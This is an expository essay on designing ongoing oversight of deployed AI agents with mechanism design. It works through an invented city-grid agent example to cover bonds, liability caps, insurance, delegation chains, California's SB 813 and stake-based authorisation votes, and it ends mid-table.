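# Designing ongoing oversight of deployed AI agents so that the deployer, the overseer and the affected parties all comply

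## The parties, the governance period and two meanings of "self-enforcing"

An AI agent is a software system that works on a task in a loop, in which it plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and starts again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes agents built on large language models this way and notes that chess engines and rule-based automation have such loops too. Ongoing oversight of a deployed agent means the rules under which it may keep running: who decides, how long a decision holds, who checks what happened and who pays if something went wrong. The design problem is to write those rules so that everyone who could break them does better by following them.

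Economists have worked on problems like this for decades. Mechanism design, which began with Leonid Hurwicz's work in 1960, studies which rules will produce a wanted outcome when people hold private information and act in their own interests. The theory of inspection games covers inspectors and the firms they may or may not visit, and the theory of repeated games covers parties who meet again and again. Papers from 2025 and 2026 apply these tools to AI. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) gives the closest formal model of the whole arrangement. It is a preprint of definitions and proofs, without experiments, so its results are only as reliable as its assumptions.

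The deployer is the company or public body that runs the agent and profits from it. The overseer inspects the deployer and the agent, rules on harm and applies sanctions. The affected parties are the people who gain or lose from the agent's operation and have a say in whether it runs. An authorisation is a decision to let the agent run, at a stated scale and on stated terms, for one governance period, which Chandra and colleagues call a generation. The authorisation lapses at the end of the period unless someone renews it.

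### The right goals and the right to run

Chandra and colleagues use "inner loop" for the question of whether an agent has the right goals, which researchers work on through training, evaluation and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings). Their "outer loop" covers who may operate the agent, for how long, with whose money, at what scale and answerable to whom.

*Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft by Bucci and Lu for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, points out that an automated system can do a task accurately while exceeding the authority it was granted. The system can also stay within its authority and do damage, because whoever granted the authority set its limits badly. Human employees mostly understand that being able to do something is different from being allowed to do it. In software, that difference exists only where a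 designer has built in a check.

But the outer loop cannot replace the inner one. A quarterly decision corrects a mistake only after it has happened, and a fine cannot undo irreversible harm. Chandra and colleagues therefore exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm from their model. They also add a safety ceiling, a limit on the agent's computing power that outside evaluators set and no vote can raise.

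### A utility and its grid agent

Suppose a utility runs an AI agent to allocate load across a city's grid. At peak hours, the agent determines which districts get less power and which large customers cut back. The authorisation lasts one quarter. The figures below are in millions and are invented for illustration.

An authorised quarter brings a profit of 10. The utility deposits a bond of 20 in advance, which it loses if the overseer makes a harm finding, a ruling (open to challenge) that an authorised run did harm. Even a utility that keeps every term faces a 5% chance of such a ruling each quarter, or about one in five years. Chandra and colleagues write the deployer's payoff from an authorised run as

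*D* × (*π* − *Λ* × *H*),

where *D* is 1 if the agent has its authorisation and 0 if not, *π* is the operating profit, *Λ* the bond, and *H* is 1 after a harm finding and 0 otherwise. On average the utility earns 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 9. (Their full formula also subtracts the cost of posting the bond, here zero, and a liability for running outside the authorised terms.)

Now suppose the utility lets the agent push peak-hour cuts onto districts that the terms protect, and sells the capacity it saves. Before any penalty for the breach, the utility gets 12 a quarter instead of 9, so the temptation to break the terms is worth 3 a quarter.

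### One governance period as a game

Game theorists draw a situation like this as a tree, called the extensive form. Each branching point, or node, is a moment when one party chooses, and each path through the tree ends in a payoff for everyone. One quarter of the grid agent's operation runs as follows, in the order that Chandra and colleagues give.

1. **Terms and bond.** Evaluators certify the safety ceiling, the terms go public, and the utility deposits its 20. Everyone can read the terms. Only the utility knows what the agent is really worth to it.
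2. **Stakes.** Residents and businesses come forward one after another and put a stake behind "run" or "halt". Each knows what the agent is worth, or costs, to them, and sees what others have staked so far. Nobody sees anyone else's true valuation.
3. **Decision.** At the deadline a fixed formula compares the two sides, giving weight to the number of backers as well as the size of their stakes. The result is public.
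4. **Licence.** If the answer is yes, whoever holds the signing key issues a compute licence, a signed permission with a budget and an expiry date that the chip checks.
5. **Run.** The agent allocates load, and the utility keeps the terms or breaks them. It knows which. The overseer and the residents do not.
6. **Evidence.** The hardware supplies attestation, cryptographic evidence of which model ran and how much compute it used. Whether the run did harm is a question for the overseer, who proposes a finding that others may challenge.
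7. **Settlement.** After a harm finding, the bond goes to harmed people who had staked against the agent. If the answer at the third move was no, the stakes go back to their owners, with a bonus for committing early. Then the next quarter begins, and everyone can consult the record of the last one.

Under this sequence, a resident who suffers harm but staked nothing on "halt" gets no share of the bond, which is hard on anyone who was too busy to object. Chandra and colleagues also have the deployer commit to the approval thresholds at the first move. Where a regulator imposes the scheme, they have an independent body operate it, and that body would be the more natural choice to set the thresholds.

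The sixth move, the overseer's ruling, is difficult because the overseer cannot tell whether the utility kept the terms or broke them. These two possibilities are separate nodes in the game, and game theorists call a group of nodes that a player cannot tell apart an information set. Attestation splits the set in some cases, such as when the utility ran a different model from the one on the licence. It cannot show whether the agent treated the protected districts fairly, because the same model on the same compute budget can allocate load fairly or unfairly, so someone has to look at what the agent did.

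Chandra and colleagues prove that the affected parties stake early and on the side they really favour, and they prove when the vote authorises the agent. The deployer has a payoff in their model, but no theorem covers its choice at the fifth move. The overseer has no payoff, and the model assumes its judgement of harm can be trusted. A design in which all three parties comply has to treat the deployer and the overseer as players too.

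### What a designer can ask of the rules

A **mechanism** is a set of rules that turns what people report or do into an outcome. It is **incentive-compatible** when doing what the rules ask is each party's best choice. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a survey the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences published with that year's economics prize, includes the classic example of sharing the cost of a joint project. Suppose two farmers are considering a drainage ditch that costs 90 and is worth 30 to the first and 70 to the second. If each pays in proportion to the value he reports, each has a reason to report too little. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves devised a rule in the early 1970s that removes this reason. The farmers dig the ditch if their reports add up to more than the cost, and each pays the cost minus what the *other* reported. If the second farmer reports 70, the first pays 90 − 70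 = 20 whatever he reports himself, so long as the ditch goes ahead. Reporting less than 30 cannot lower his fee and may lose him a ditch that is worth 10 more than he pays. Reporting the true value is his best choice even if his neighbour lies.

But the second farmer pays 90 − 30 = 60, so the two fees total 80 and someone else has to cover the remaining 10. Rules can give everyone the right incentives and still not raise enough money to cover their costs, which matters when they include an overseer whose staff must be paid.

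**Willing participation**, which economists call the participation constraint, means that taking part leaves nobody worse off than staying out. A farmer whose land is already dry would refuse to join a scheme that charged him for the ditch. Hurwicz proved in 1972 that in a standard exchange economy, no mechanism can make honesty everyone's best policy, satisfy willing participation and produce a fully efficient result. Requiring everyone's consent can also delay improvements. English villages drained their marshes and enclosed their fields much earlier than French ones, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences relays the explanation that French villages required unanimity. The utility will take part willingly only if 9 a quarter is more than it would earn without the agent. The residents, by contrast, cannot leave the grid, though they can decline to vote.

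Game theorists predict what parties will do by looking for an equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no party can gain by changing its plan while the others keep theirs. When parties move in sequence, this test is too weak, because it allows threats that nobody would carry out. Suppose the overseer threatens to shut the agent down for a year after any breach. It would lose 5 from a shutdown, through complaints and political trouble, but only 1 from sending a warning letter. It is a Nash equilibrium for the utility to comply and the overseer to stand ready to shut the agent down, since the overseer never has to carry out the threat. But after a breach, the overseer would send the letter. The utility can work this out in advance, so it breaches and takes its 12. A **subgame-perfect equilibrium** rules out such threats by requiring the plans to be best replies from every point in the tree onward,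 including points the parties expect never to reach.

When some parties hold private information, the corresponding concept is a **perfect Bayesian equilibrium**. Each party does the best it can given its beliefs, and updates those beliefs by the rules of probability as it observes the others' actions. Suppose half of all utilities are careful and half careless. Careful ones always post the bond, and careless ones, who expect to lose it, post it one time in four. A resident who sees a bond can then infer that the utility is careful with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.125), or 80%. For this to be an equilibrium, a careless utility must also have nothing to gain by posting more often. Chandra and colleagues use this concept and treat the bond as this kind of signal. However, their main theorem, on when the vote authorises the agent, assumes that everybody's valuations are common knowledge. They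 assert that the theorem extends to private valuations but do not work out the beliefs this would require.

**Commitment** is the ability to bind oneself now to an act one may later prefer not to carry out. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) discusses the standard example of a general who burns the bridges behind his own troops so that the enemy knows he will not retreat. This works because he cannot easily rebuild them. A bond already on deposit commits its owner in a similar way, whereas a promise to pay 20 later can still be broken. Often one party can commit more firmly than the other. Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, studied a principal who can bind himself to the current agreement and an agent (in the economist's sense, a person who acts for another) who can go back on it.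 The city and its utility are in much the same position, since the city grants the quarter and the utility may cheat during it.

The **discount factor** is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit received next period. At 0.9, the 9 that the utility receives next quarter is worth 8.1 now, and the 9 it receives the quarter after is worth about 7.3. The higher the discount factor, the more a party has to lose by acting in a way that reduces its future payoffs.

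### Enforced by device, enforced by incentive

The phrase "self-enforcing" has two easily confused meanings in this literature. Chandra and colleagues use it for hardware. The authorisation is a signed licence, and the chip stops when the licence expires or its budget runs out, so nobody has to sue or send an inspector. I call this enforcement by device.

The older meaning, enforcement by incentive, comes from economics. Telser (1987), in *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, defined such an agreement as one that stays in force only as long as each party believes it does better by continuing than by ending it. No third party rules on violations or assesses damages. A party that discovers a breach can only end the agreement, and the other side weighs the gain from cheating against the future benefits it would lose. The governance of an AI agent needs a looser version, since an overseer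 does rule on violations, but the test is still whether every party that could break the rules, including the overseer, does better by keeping them.

Unlike an incentive, a device works at once, even on a deployer who is reckless or miscalculates. It can also make stopping the default. Bucci and Lu argue that a system which cannot verify its authorisation should decline to act, even during a network outage, and a licence with an expiry date has the same default. The agent stops unless someone signs a renewal, so an overseer whose threat of a shutdown was empty can stop it by doing nothing. An overseer who wants to avoid trouble can still renew the licence, however.

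A locked chip stops an unlicensed run, but it has no effect on what the utility does inside a licensed one, so it does not prevent the breach worth 3, the cuts to protected districts. It also does not restrain the person who signs the licenses. Chandra and colleagues say that whoever holds the signing key is the governance authority, and they list custody of the key among their model's trust assumptions. If the key holder will sign anything for a fee, the hardware will enforce a corrupt decision.

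An incentive can secure compliance without a lock. If the terms also made the utility forfeit its bond for a proven breach, and proof were certain, a breach would lose it 20 to gain 3, so it would comply even on an ordinary unlocked computer. The weak point is the assumption that proof is certain, because that depends on how often the overseer checks.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences works through the example of a price-fixing cartel, which incentives alone can hold together even though members are able to cheat and no outsider enforces the agreement. Several identical sellers all charge the monopoly price. Any one of them could undercut the rest and take the whole market for one period, but the others would then drop their prices to cost and profits would vanish for good. With *n* sellers and a discount factor *δ*, staying in earns a seller 1/*n* of the monopoly profit in every period,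 worth 1/(*n*(1 − *δ*)) of one period's monopoly profit in total, while undercutting earns the whole monopoly profit once. The cartel holds if *δ* is at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.9 for ten.

The customers would prefer that the agreement collapse. A self-enforcing agreement benefits its parties, and an understanding between a utility and its overseer to keep findings of harm rare could be as stable as an honest one. The residents would then be in the customers' position.

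## Choosing deployments that fit and giving the deployer a reason to take part

The grid agent suits this kind of oversight unusually well. The people who gain and lose from it live in one city, the utility already bills them, and a better allocation next quarter can mostly make up for a bad one. A designer should check whether a deployment is suitable before writing any terms. Chandra and colleagues list seven criteria for this and score eight kinds of agent on five of them. The table gives their scores for the grid agent and for an agent that moderates an online community.

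| Criterion | What goes wrong without it | Grid agent | Content moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded community | Nobody can say who gets a vote | Yes | Yes |
| Reversible impact | A halt or a fine comes too late | Yes | Yes |
| Operation that scales with compute | Rationing compute does not ration harm | Yes | Partly |
| Real disagreement | One side of the vote is empty | Yes | Yes |
| Outcomes an overseer can check | Nobody can settle the bond | Yes | No |
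| Repeated operation | There is nothing to renew | Not scored | Not scored |
| Standing to authorise | The vote carries no authority | Not scored | Not scored |

Two of the grid agent's scores seem too favorable. A power cut is not reversible for someone who depends on a ventilator at home, so the terms would have to prevent the agent from cutting power to such households. And the agent needs no extra compute to treat a protected district badly, so limiting its compute budget does little to prevent this short of shutting the agent down.

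The scheme's voting would work for content moderation, because forum members know who belongs, can restore a deleted post and disagree about what should stay up. Its penalties would not work, because content moderation fails only one criterion, though an important one. Whether deleting a post did harm is often a matter of opinion, so a bond that depends on a finding of harm would depend on the overseer's opinion. Chandra and colleagues rate the fit as medium.

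They reject the general-purpose consumer chatbot. Its users and the people they affect are not a defined group, it carries a small risk of catastrophe, and its harm has little to do with compute, since a reply that encourages a suicide may use no more compute than one that gives a recipe. California has addressed part of this problem through ordinary legislation. According to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots.

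A weapon does not fit this kind of oversight because its effects are irreversible. If it kills someone, a bond cannot compensate them and a vote next quarter cannot undo the death. The people it targets are the most affected parties, and no operator would give them a vote. Chandra and colleagues leave the decision about such systems to outside safety limits.

An agent that passes the test may still be the wrong choice for the job. *Intelligent AI Delegation (2026)* points out that close monitoring of high-consequence tasks can cost so much that using a human is cheaper.

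### Three routes to adoption

Chandra and colleagues do not expect a company to adopt their scheme as a product feature, because it gives outsiders the power to stop the company's agent. They describe three other ways it could come about.

A **legal mandate** would require certain high-impact agents to run under participatory authorisation, much as a clinical trial runs under an independent board that monitors its safety data. This is the only route that supports the whole scheme, but it depends on a legislature or regulator willing to act. A deployer can still break the law, so its incentives matter here too.

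Under **cooperative ownership**, the people who use the agent also govern it. The owner might be a city, a scientific consortium or a platform cooperative. Members receive the profits and pay the fines, so there is much less conflict between deployer and voters. Members can still harm one another. For example, five districts could vote to put the peak-hour cuts on the sixth, and a formula that rewards the number of backers would make this easier.

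A **gate inside a laboratory** is a simpler version, in which the lab must reauthorise a risky agent before it can continue. A lab can set one up without anyone's permission. But the overseer then works for the deployer and outsiders have no vote, so the gate suits agents whose effects stay within the lab.

Outside the cooperative route, the deployer needs a reason to join, and Chandra and colleagues rely on liability to provide it.

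### What the utility gains by joining

A safe harbour is a legal cap on liability for a deployer that stays within its authorised terms. In the full version of the deployer's payoff it appears as an extra term:

*D* × (*π* − *Λ* × *H*) − *L* × (1 − *E*) − posting cost.

The first part is the payoff from an authorised run, as before. *E* is 1 if the agent ran within the authorised terms, and *L* is the liability a deployer faces outside them. The utility can lose at most its bond within those terms, whereas *L* has no upper limit.

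The utility earns 9 a quarter inside the terms. Suppose that outside the scheme it earns 12, the same as it would get by breaking the terms, because nothing protects any district. With an *L* of 100, the formula gives it 12 − 100 = −88, and it joins at once. But Chandra and colleagues charge *L* with certainty, and in practice somebody has to notice the harm, sue and win. If *q* is the chance that the utility has to pay in a given quarter, it joins when

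9 ≥ 12 − 100*q*, that is, when *q* is at least 3%.

A 3% chance of paying each quarter means paying about once in eight years. Courts usually act only after harm, so if a careless utility does harm in 9% of quarters, one harmful quarter in three has to end in full payment. That is hard to achieve when the damage is spread thinly over thousands of households, few of whom will sue.

The threshold for *q* depends on the cost of the bond and on how much the company running the agent owns. If tying up 20 for the bond costs the utility 2% a quarter, its payoff inside the scheme falls to 8.6 and *q* has to reach 3.4%. If the company running the agent owns only 20, it can pay no more than that, and *q* has to reach 15%. Chandra and colleagues concede that without a liability regime "with teeth" outside the scheme, only the cooperative route remains.

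If a harmful failure does damage of 100, the cap adds an average of 4 a quarter to the utility's payoff. Without it, a utility that stays within the terms would owe the full 100 in 5% of quarters, earn an average of 10 − 5 = 5 a quarter, and join only if *q* were at least 7%. Harmed residents bear the cost of the cap, because they are not compensated for 80 of every 100 in damage.

Chandra and colleagues limit the cap to conduct that the hardware can confirm stayed within the terms. Attestation does not cover which districts lost power, so a utility that cut off protected districts could count as within the terms and keep its cap. To prevent this, the overseer needs the authority to withdraw the cap on evidence from its own inspections.

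### How large the bond must be

A bond should also make care worth its cost. Suppose that routine testing of the agent costs the utility 0.5 a quarter and cuts the chance of a harm finding from 9% to 5%. (The profit of 10 is what remains after paying for it.) Testing saves the utility 4% of the bond on average, so it is worthwhile when

0.04 × *Λ* ≥ 0.5, that is, when the bond is at least 12.5.

The bond must be at least the cost of care divided by the reduction in the chance of a harm finding. With the bond of 20, a utility that tests earns 9, and one that skips testing earns 10.5 − 0.09 × 20 = 8.7. With a bond of 10, it would earn 9.5 with testing and 9.6 without, so it would stop testing. If the overseer misses half of all harms, the minimum bond doubles from 12.5 to 25. A deployer that also expects to lose years of profit after a harm finding needs a smaller bond.

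The bond must be small enough that the utility will agree to take part. A careful utility earns 10 − 0.05 × *Λ* if it accepts the terms, so when *q* is exactly 3% it will post at most 20, and the designer has to choose a bond between 12.5 and 20. When *q* falls below about 2.6%, no bond is both large enough to make the utility test and small enough for it to accept, so weak courts limit how much care the designer can require.

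### When the harm exceeds the bond

The most serious objection to the safe harbour is the judgment-proof problem, which predates AI. A party is judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full what a court orders it to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that someone with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Such parties therefore take too little care and engage in risky activities too often. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing losses in the billions.

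Let *x* be spending on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident, *h* the harm and *y* the injurer's assets. The best *x* for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*. When *y* is smaller than *h*, the injurer instead minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *y*, and so spends less on care. A liability cap has the same effect on a party that could have paid in full. A utility worth 1,000 whose liability is capped at 20 will take only as much care as one worth 20.

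Suppose the utility could add a second precaution, human review of every peak-hour plan, for 2 a quarter. Review cuts the chance of harm from 5% to 1%, and a harmful failure still does damage of 100. Review prevents 4 of expected damage, more than it costs, so the utility ought to pay for it. But with a bond of 20, review would save the utility only 0.8, so the utility does not pay for it.

The most direct remedy is a larger bond. For each bond size, the table shows what the utility does, what it earns, and how likely outside liability would have to be for the utility to join.

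| Bond | Precautions taken | Utility's payoff | Expected damage | Minimum *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 9.6 | 9 | 2.4% |
| 20 | Testing | 9.0 | 5 | 3.0% |
| 60 | Testing and review | 7.4 | 1 | 4.6% |
| 100 | Testing and review | 7.0 | 1 | 5.0% |

Raising the bond from 20 to 60 cuts expected damage by 4 a quarter, but it also requires courts that make outside deployers pay 50% more often. A bond of 100 would compensate residents in full, but it would not lead to any more care than a bond of 60.

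Large bonds also keep out operators who cannot raise the money. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, studied a rule that bars people with too few assets from a risky activity, and proved that the best requirement is always lower than the full harm. Setting it slightly below the full harm admits people whose incentives are almost right, some of whom run activities worth having. His model describes individuals, but he expects many of its conclusions to hold for firms.

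Another remedy is to take the bond only when the utility neglected a required precaution, as in negligence law. The utility would then risk the whole bond in 5% of quarters if it skipped the review and nothing if it carried the review out, so a bond of 40 would be enough where the ordinary rule needs 50. Shavell found that a negligence rule gives this stronger incentive in general. But residents harmed despite proper care receive nothing, and the utility has no reason to count that harm when it decides whether to run the agent at all. The overseer also has to be able to tell whether the review took place.

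*When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* discusses how some judgment-proof parties take too much care. This can happen because a court can't take money they have already spent on precautions, which makes precautions cheap for them. A bond already on deposit removes that effect, since the utility cannot spend it.

### Insurance

The designer could keep the bond at 20 and require the utility to insure the other 80. An insurer that can see whether the review takes place would charge 4 a quarter without it and 0.8 with it. Including the smaller expected loss on the bond, the review now saves the utility 4 and costs 2, so the utility pays for it. The utility ends up with 7, the same as with a bond of 100, but ties up only a fifth of the cash.

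If the insurer cannot see whether the review takes place, it charges the same premium either way. The review again saves the utility only 0.8, so the utility skips it, and the insurer, expecting this, charges 4. The utility then earns 5 and joins only if *q* is at least 7%. Shavell concluded that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they cannot. When they cannot observe it, a plain asset requirement may work better. If the policy also covered the bond, the utility would lose its reason even to test, so the terms should forbid that unless the insurer can check.

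Liability insurance has to be compulsory. Shavell proved that a risk-neutral party that cannot pay for all the harm it might do will not buy insurance voluntarily, because part of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on someone else.

How well insurers police their customers is disputed. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, collects cases in which insurers audited firms, enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, and others in which they underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. He works for an AI insurer, though he states that it did not fund the research. He proposes a narrow mandate requiring companies that build the most advanced models to insure against catastrophic risks. The mandate would encourage a specialised insurer, ideally one its customers own jointly, and forbid a company from insuring itself through a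 captive subsidiary.

The harms where Trout expects the most from insurers are therefore among those the fit test excludes. He expects much less from insurers where risks are small or fall on customers, mainly because market pressure already encourages care there. A grid is a partial exception, since residents cannot leave a utility they dislike. *Acting with AI (2026)* warns that insurance invites carelessness unless liability also depends on verifying that the agent kept within its constraints, and this applies to both settings.

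### When agents hand work to other agents

The utility's agent might pass demand forecasting to a second agent and customer notices to a third, each from a different company. Under existing law, a principal can be liable for carelessly choosing the agent it relies on. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems (2025)* extends this to AI and suggests that once an AI agent picks other agents, the human principal's liability is more likely to come from careless supervision.

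In *The Price of Over-Delegation*, Hoshino models the choice as a Stackelberg game, in which one party moves first and the others respond. A regulator sets the share of liability that developers bear, and the developers then decide how many pieces to split a task into. Each handoff loses some context and adds auditing work, and other people bear part of that cost. Hoshino proves that whenever developers bear less than the full cost, they split the work more finely than is best for society.

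An invented example shows why. Suppose a developer gains 6 from a first handoff, 4 from a second and 2 from a third, and each handoff creates costs of 3. If the developer bears the whole cost, it stops after two. If it bears half, it also makes the third, gaining 0.5 while everyone together loses 1. With a bond of 20 and damage of 100, the utility bears only a fifth of the cost, so a safe harbour could encourage long chains of agents in the same way.

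Hoshino finds that the best liability share is below 100% because enforcing liability costs money. The regulator should raise the share until the gain from a further increase no longer covers the extra enforcement cost. At that share, the remaining loss grows with the square of the enforcement cost, so halving the cost would cut the loss to about a quarter. Hoshino derives this result theoretically, for tasks that pass along a sequence of steps.

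### Where the law stands in late 2026

California considered a safe harbour for AI but did not enact it. The March 2025 version of the bill, SB 813, would have given a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct, if a state-designated private body had certified the AI system. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), gave the example of a company that noticed serious faults in a certified self-driving system and put the cars on the road anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover from the company or the developer. The committee added that deployers would be better off not looking for dangers, so that nobody could show they had intended the harm. The bill offered a safe harbour without requiring a bond, and would have removed more of the incentive to take care than Shavell's analysis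 suggests a partial cap would.

The bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume that the developer of a certified system had taken due care unless evidence showed otherwise. Further amendments in August 2026 dropped a planned state commission and state-set safety standards. BSA, a software industry association, welcomed these changes.

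Governor Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), sets up a voluntary system of state-designated auditors. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The law contains no bond, duty to insure or cap on damages. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* suggests that the clause on lawsuits may make an audit a mitigating factor, though the clause's exact meaning is unclear.

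In the utility's terms, an audit under SB 813 may lower *q* but does not change *L*. If it cuts the chance of having to pay from 5% to 4%, it is worth 1 a quarter. But a deployer can get that benefit without giving residents any vote, so a lenient reading of the clause would make it harder to persuade deployers to join a scheme like Chandra and colleagues'.

Other measures are less advanced. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would license organisations to verify how companies reduce AI risks. Academic support for compulsory AI insurance includes Trout's proposal, and *Acting with AI* notes that insurers already sell AI liability cover without a mandate.

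California may still move closer to a mandate. On 18 September Newsom ordered a study of whether to place independent verifiers inside companies that build frontier models and whether to require a government-verified "kill switch". According to Mondaq, the recommendations are due by 16 November 2026.

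## Letting affected parties authorise or halt the agent

Once the utility has accepted its terms and posted its bond, someone has to decide each quarter whether the grid agent may run. The utility would always say yes, and the overseer cannot know what the agent is worth to each bakery or household. Residents and businesses therefore decide through their stakes. The rule Chandra and colleagues use to count those stakes comes from work on how neighbours can pay for something they will all use when each would rather the others paid.

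### A threshold with refunds

Suppose some neighbours want a streetlight, and each may pledge any amount. If the pledges cover the cost, the light goes up. Otherwise, everyone gets their money back. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, analysed this game with a light that costs 1 and two neighbours who each value it at 0.6. Together they gain 0.2 by building it. But if each expects the other to pledge nothing, neither will pledge, because building it alone would mean paying 1 for something worth 0.6.

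Bagnoli and Lipman rule this outcome out with two requirements. First, nobody makes a pledge if another pledge would do at least as well whatever the others do, and sometimes better. Second, people's plans must still make sense if others occasionally make mistakes. Under the first requirement, nobody pledges more than 0.6, so each neighbour knows that a pledge below 0.4 can never get the light built. Bagnoli and Lipman prove that in every equilibrium meeting both requirements, the light is built if its total value exceeds its cost, and nobody pays more than the light is worth to them.

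The proof assumes complete information, meaning that everyone knows how much the light is worth to everyone else. A little uncertainty does not change the result much, but with a lot of uncertainty people may pledge less and gamble that others will cover the gap.

The result also depends on the decision being yes or no. Suppose two neighbours each value a first light at 1 and a second at 0.7, and one light costs 1 while two cost 2.3. Two lights are best, since the second adds 1.4 in total value and 1.3 in cost. But to raise 2.3, one neighbour must give at least 1.15. That neighbour gains by giving 1 less, because the first light still goes up and they lose only the second, worth 0.7 to them. So pledges for two lights never hold. The grid agent's vote is yes or no, but a yes releases more compute when the margin of support is larger. The residents' payoffs in the model ignore this, so the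 model doesn't cover backers who want the agent to run at a larger scale and leave others to pay for it.

### Bonuses when pledges fall short

Zubrickas (2014), in *The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses*, changed what happens when the pledges fall short. Contributors get their money back plus a share of a bonus pool *B*, in proportion to their pledge:

bonus = (own pledge / total pledges) × *B*.

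With a bonus pool of 0.1, both neighbours pledging nothing is no longer an equilibrium, because either could pledge a penny and collect the whole pool. Each keeps raising their pledge to win a larger share until the total reaches the cost and the light is installed. Nobody then receives a bonus, so in equilibrium the sponsor pays nothing.

*Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017) limits the pool to the net value of the project, which is 0.2 for the streetlight. With a pool of 0.3, the neighbours would earn more from failing to build the light than from building it. A pool of exactly 0.2 also settles how they divide the cost. Each neighbour would prefer failure to paying more than five-sixths of what the light is worth to them, and the light can be built only if both pay that much. *The provision point mechanism with reward money* (Zubrickas) shows that the equilibrium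 is unique for one such pool size.

### Paying early pledges more

These bonuses do not depend on when someone pledges, so everybody waits until the deadline to see whether the others will pay. Praphul Chandra, Sujit Gujar and Y. Narahari dealt with this in 2016 by paying the bonus in securities, certificates that are worth 1 each if the project fails and nothing if it goes ahead. The price of a security rises as more people buy. Suppose an early backer and a late backer each stake 4, and the early one pays 0.5 per security while the late one pays 0.8. The early backer gets 8 securities and the late one gets 5. If the project fails, the early backer gets back 8, a bonus of 4, and the late one gets back 5, a bonus of 1.

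In the actual design a cost function *C*₀ sets the price, where *C*₀(*q*) is the total that buyers have paid once the market has issued *q* securities. Someone who stakes *x* receives

*r* = *C*₀⁻¹(*x* + *C*₀(*q*)) − *q*

securities, which is the number that *x* buys at the current point on the curve. *Referral-Embedded Provision Point Mechanisms for Crowdfunding of Public Projects* (2016) summarises the outcome: the project gets its funding in equilibrium, so again nobody collects a bonus. The drawback is complexity. *Designing Refund Bonus Schemes for Provision Point Mechanism in Civic Crowdfunding* (2018) describes the securities market as expensive to compute and costly to run as a smart contract, a program that executes payments on a blockchain.

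### A market for and a market against

None of these schemes gives people who want the project stopped a say. Damle, Moti and colleagues (2019), in *Civic Crowdfunding for Agents with Negative Valuations and Agents with Asymmetric Beliefs*, use the example of a garbage dump that most of a town wants but its future neighbours do not. They run two parallel markets, one for the dump and one against it, each with its own target. The town builds the dump if the stakes for it reach their target first, and rejects it if the stakes against it do.

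With two markets, people may be tempted to stake on the side with the better bonus. Damle and colleagues calculate the bonus from whichever market has issued fewer securities, so a given stake earns the same bonus on either side. In their design, each side pays only if it gets its way. If the town rejects the dump, the objectors lose their stakes and the supporters get theirs back with a bonus. If the town builds it, the reverse happens. Chandra and Gujar also worked on this design, but their 2026 model settles the objectors' stakes differently, which causes problems later.

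### Counting backers as well as money

The last ingredient is quadratic funding, which Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, devised for sharing out a sponsor's money among public projects. A project that receives contributions *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on gets

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)²

in total, and the sponsor makes up the difference. Five people who give 4 each contribute 20, but the project receives (5 × 2)² = 100, of which the sponsor pays 80. One person who gives 20 gets no match at all.

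The formula uses square roots to counter free-riding. Without a match, people give only as long as another dollar of funding is worth at least a dollar to them personally, ignoring its value to everyone else. Under the formula, when five people have each given 4, an extra dollar from one of them raises the project's funding by about 5 dollars. That person will therefore keep giving until another dollar of funding is worth only 20 cents to them. When all five reach that point, another dollar is worth 5 × 20 cents, or one dollar, to the group, which is the efficient level of funding. Buterin and colleagues prove this in general for people who care about their own payoff and ignore the taxes that pay for the match. If people take those taxes into account, projects end up somewhat underfunded.

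Chandra and colleagues use the funding formula without a sponsor. They treat the 100 as a score, which they call effective support, and nobody pays the remaining 80. The efficiency proof is about how much money a project should get, so it does not apply to deciding whether an agent should run.

### The gate over three quarters

At the deadline the scheme works out effective support for the agent, *S*⁺, and against it, *S*⁻. The agent may run in the coming quarter only if all of the following hold:

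- outside evaluators have certified that the agent is within its safety limits,
- *S*⁺ is at least a fixed floor, *H*⁰, and
- *S*⁺ − *S*⁻ is at least a margin, which is *κ*ₛₜₐᵣₜ if the agent was not running last quarter and a smaller number, *κ*ₕₐₗₜ, if it was.

If the first condition, the floor, is not met, the agent stops even if every resident has backed it. The floor prevents a few enthusiasts from getting the agent running when nobody else takes part. If the floor is 50 and a single backer stakes 40 with no opposition, the agent still does not run.

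The table shows the grid agent over three quarters, with a floor of 50, a start margin of 30 and a halt margin of 10. The first quarter uses Chandra and colleagues' example, in which five backers stake 4 each and one objector stakes 36. The agent runs even though the objector has put up more money than the backers' combined 20. The thresholds and the later quarters are invented.

| Quarter | Stakes for | Stakes against | *S*⁺ | *S*⁻ | Difference | Margin needed | Result |
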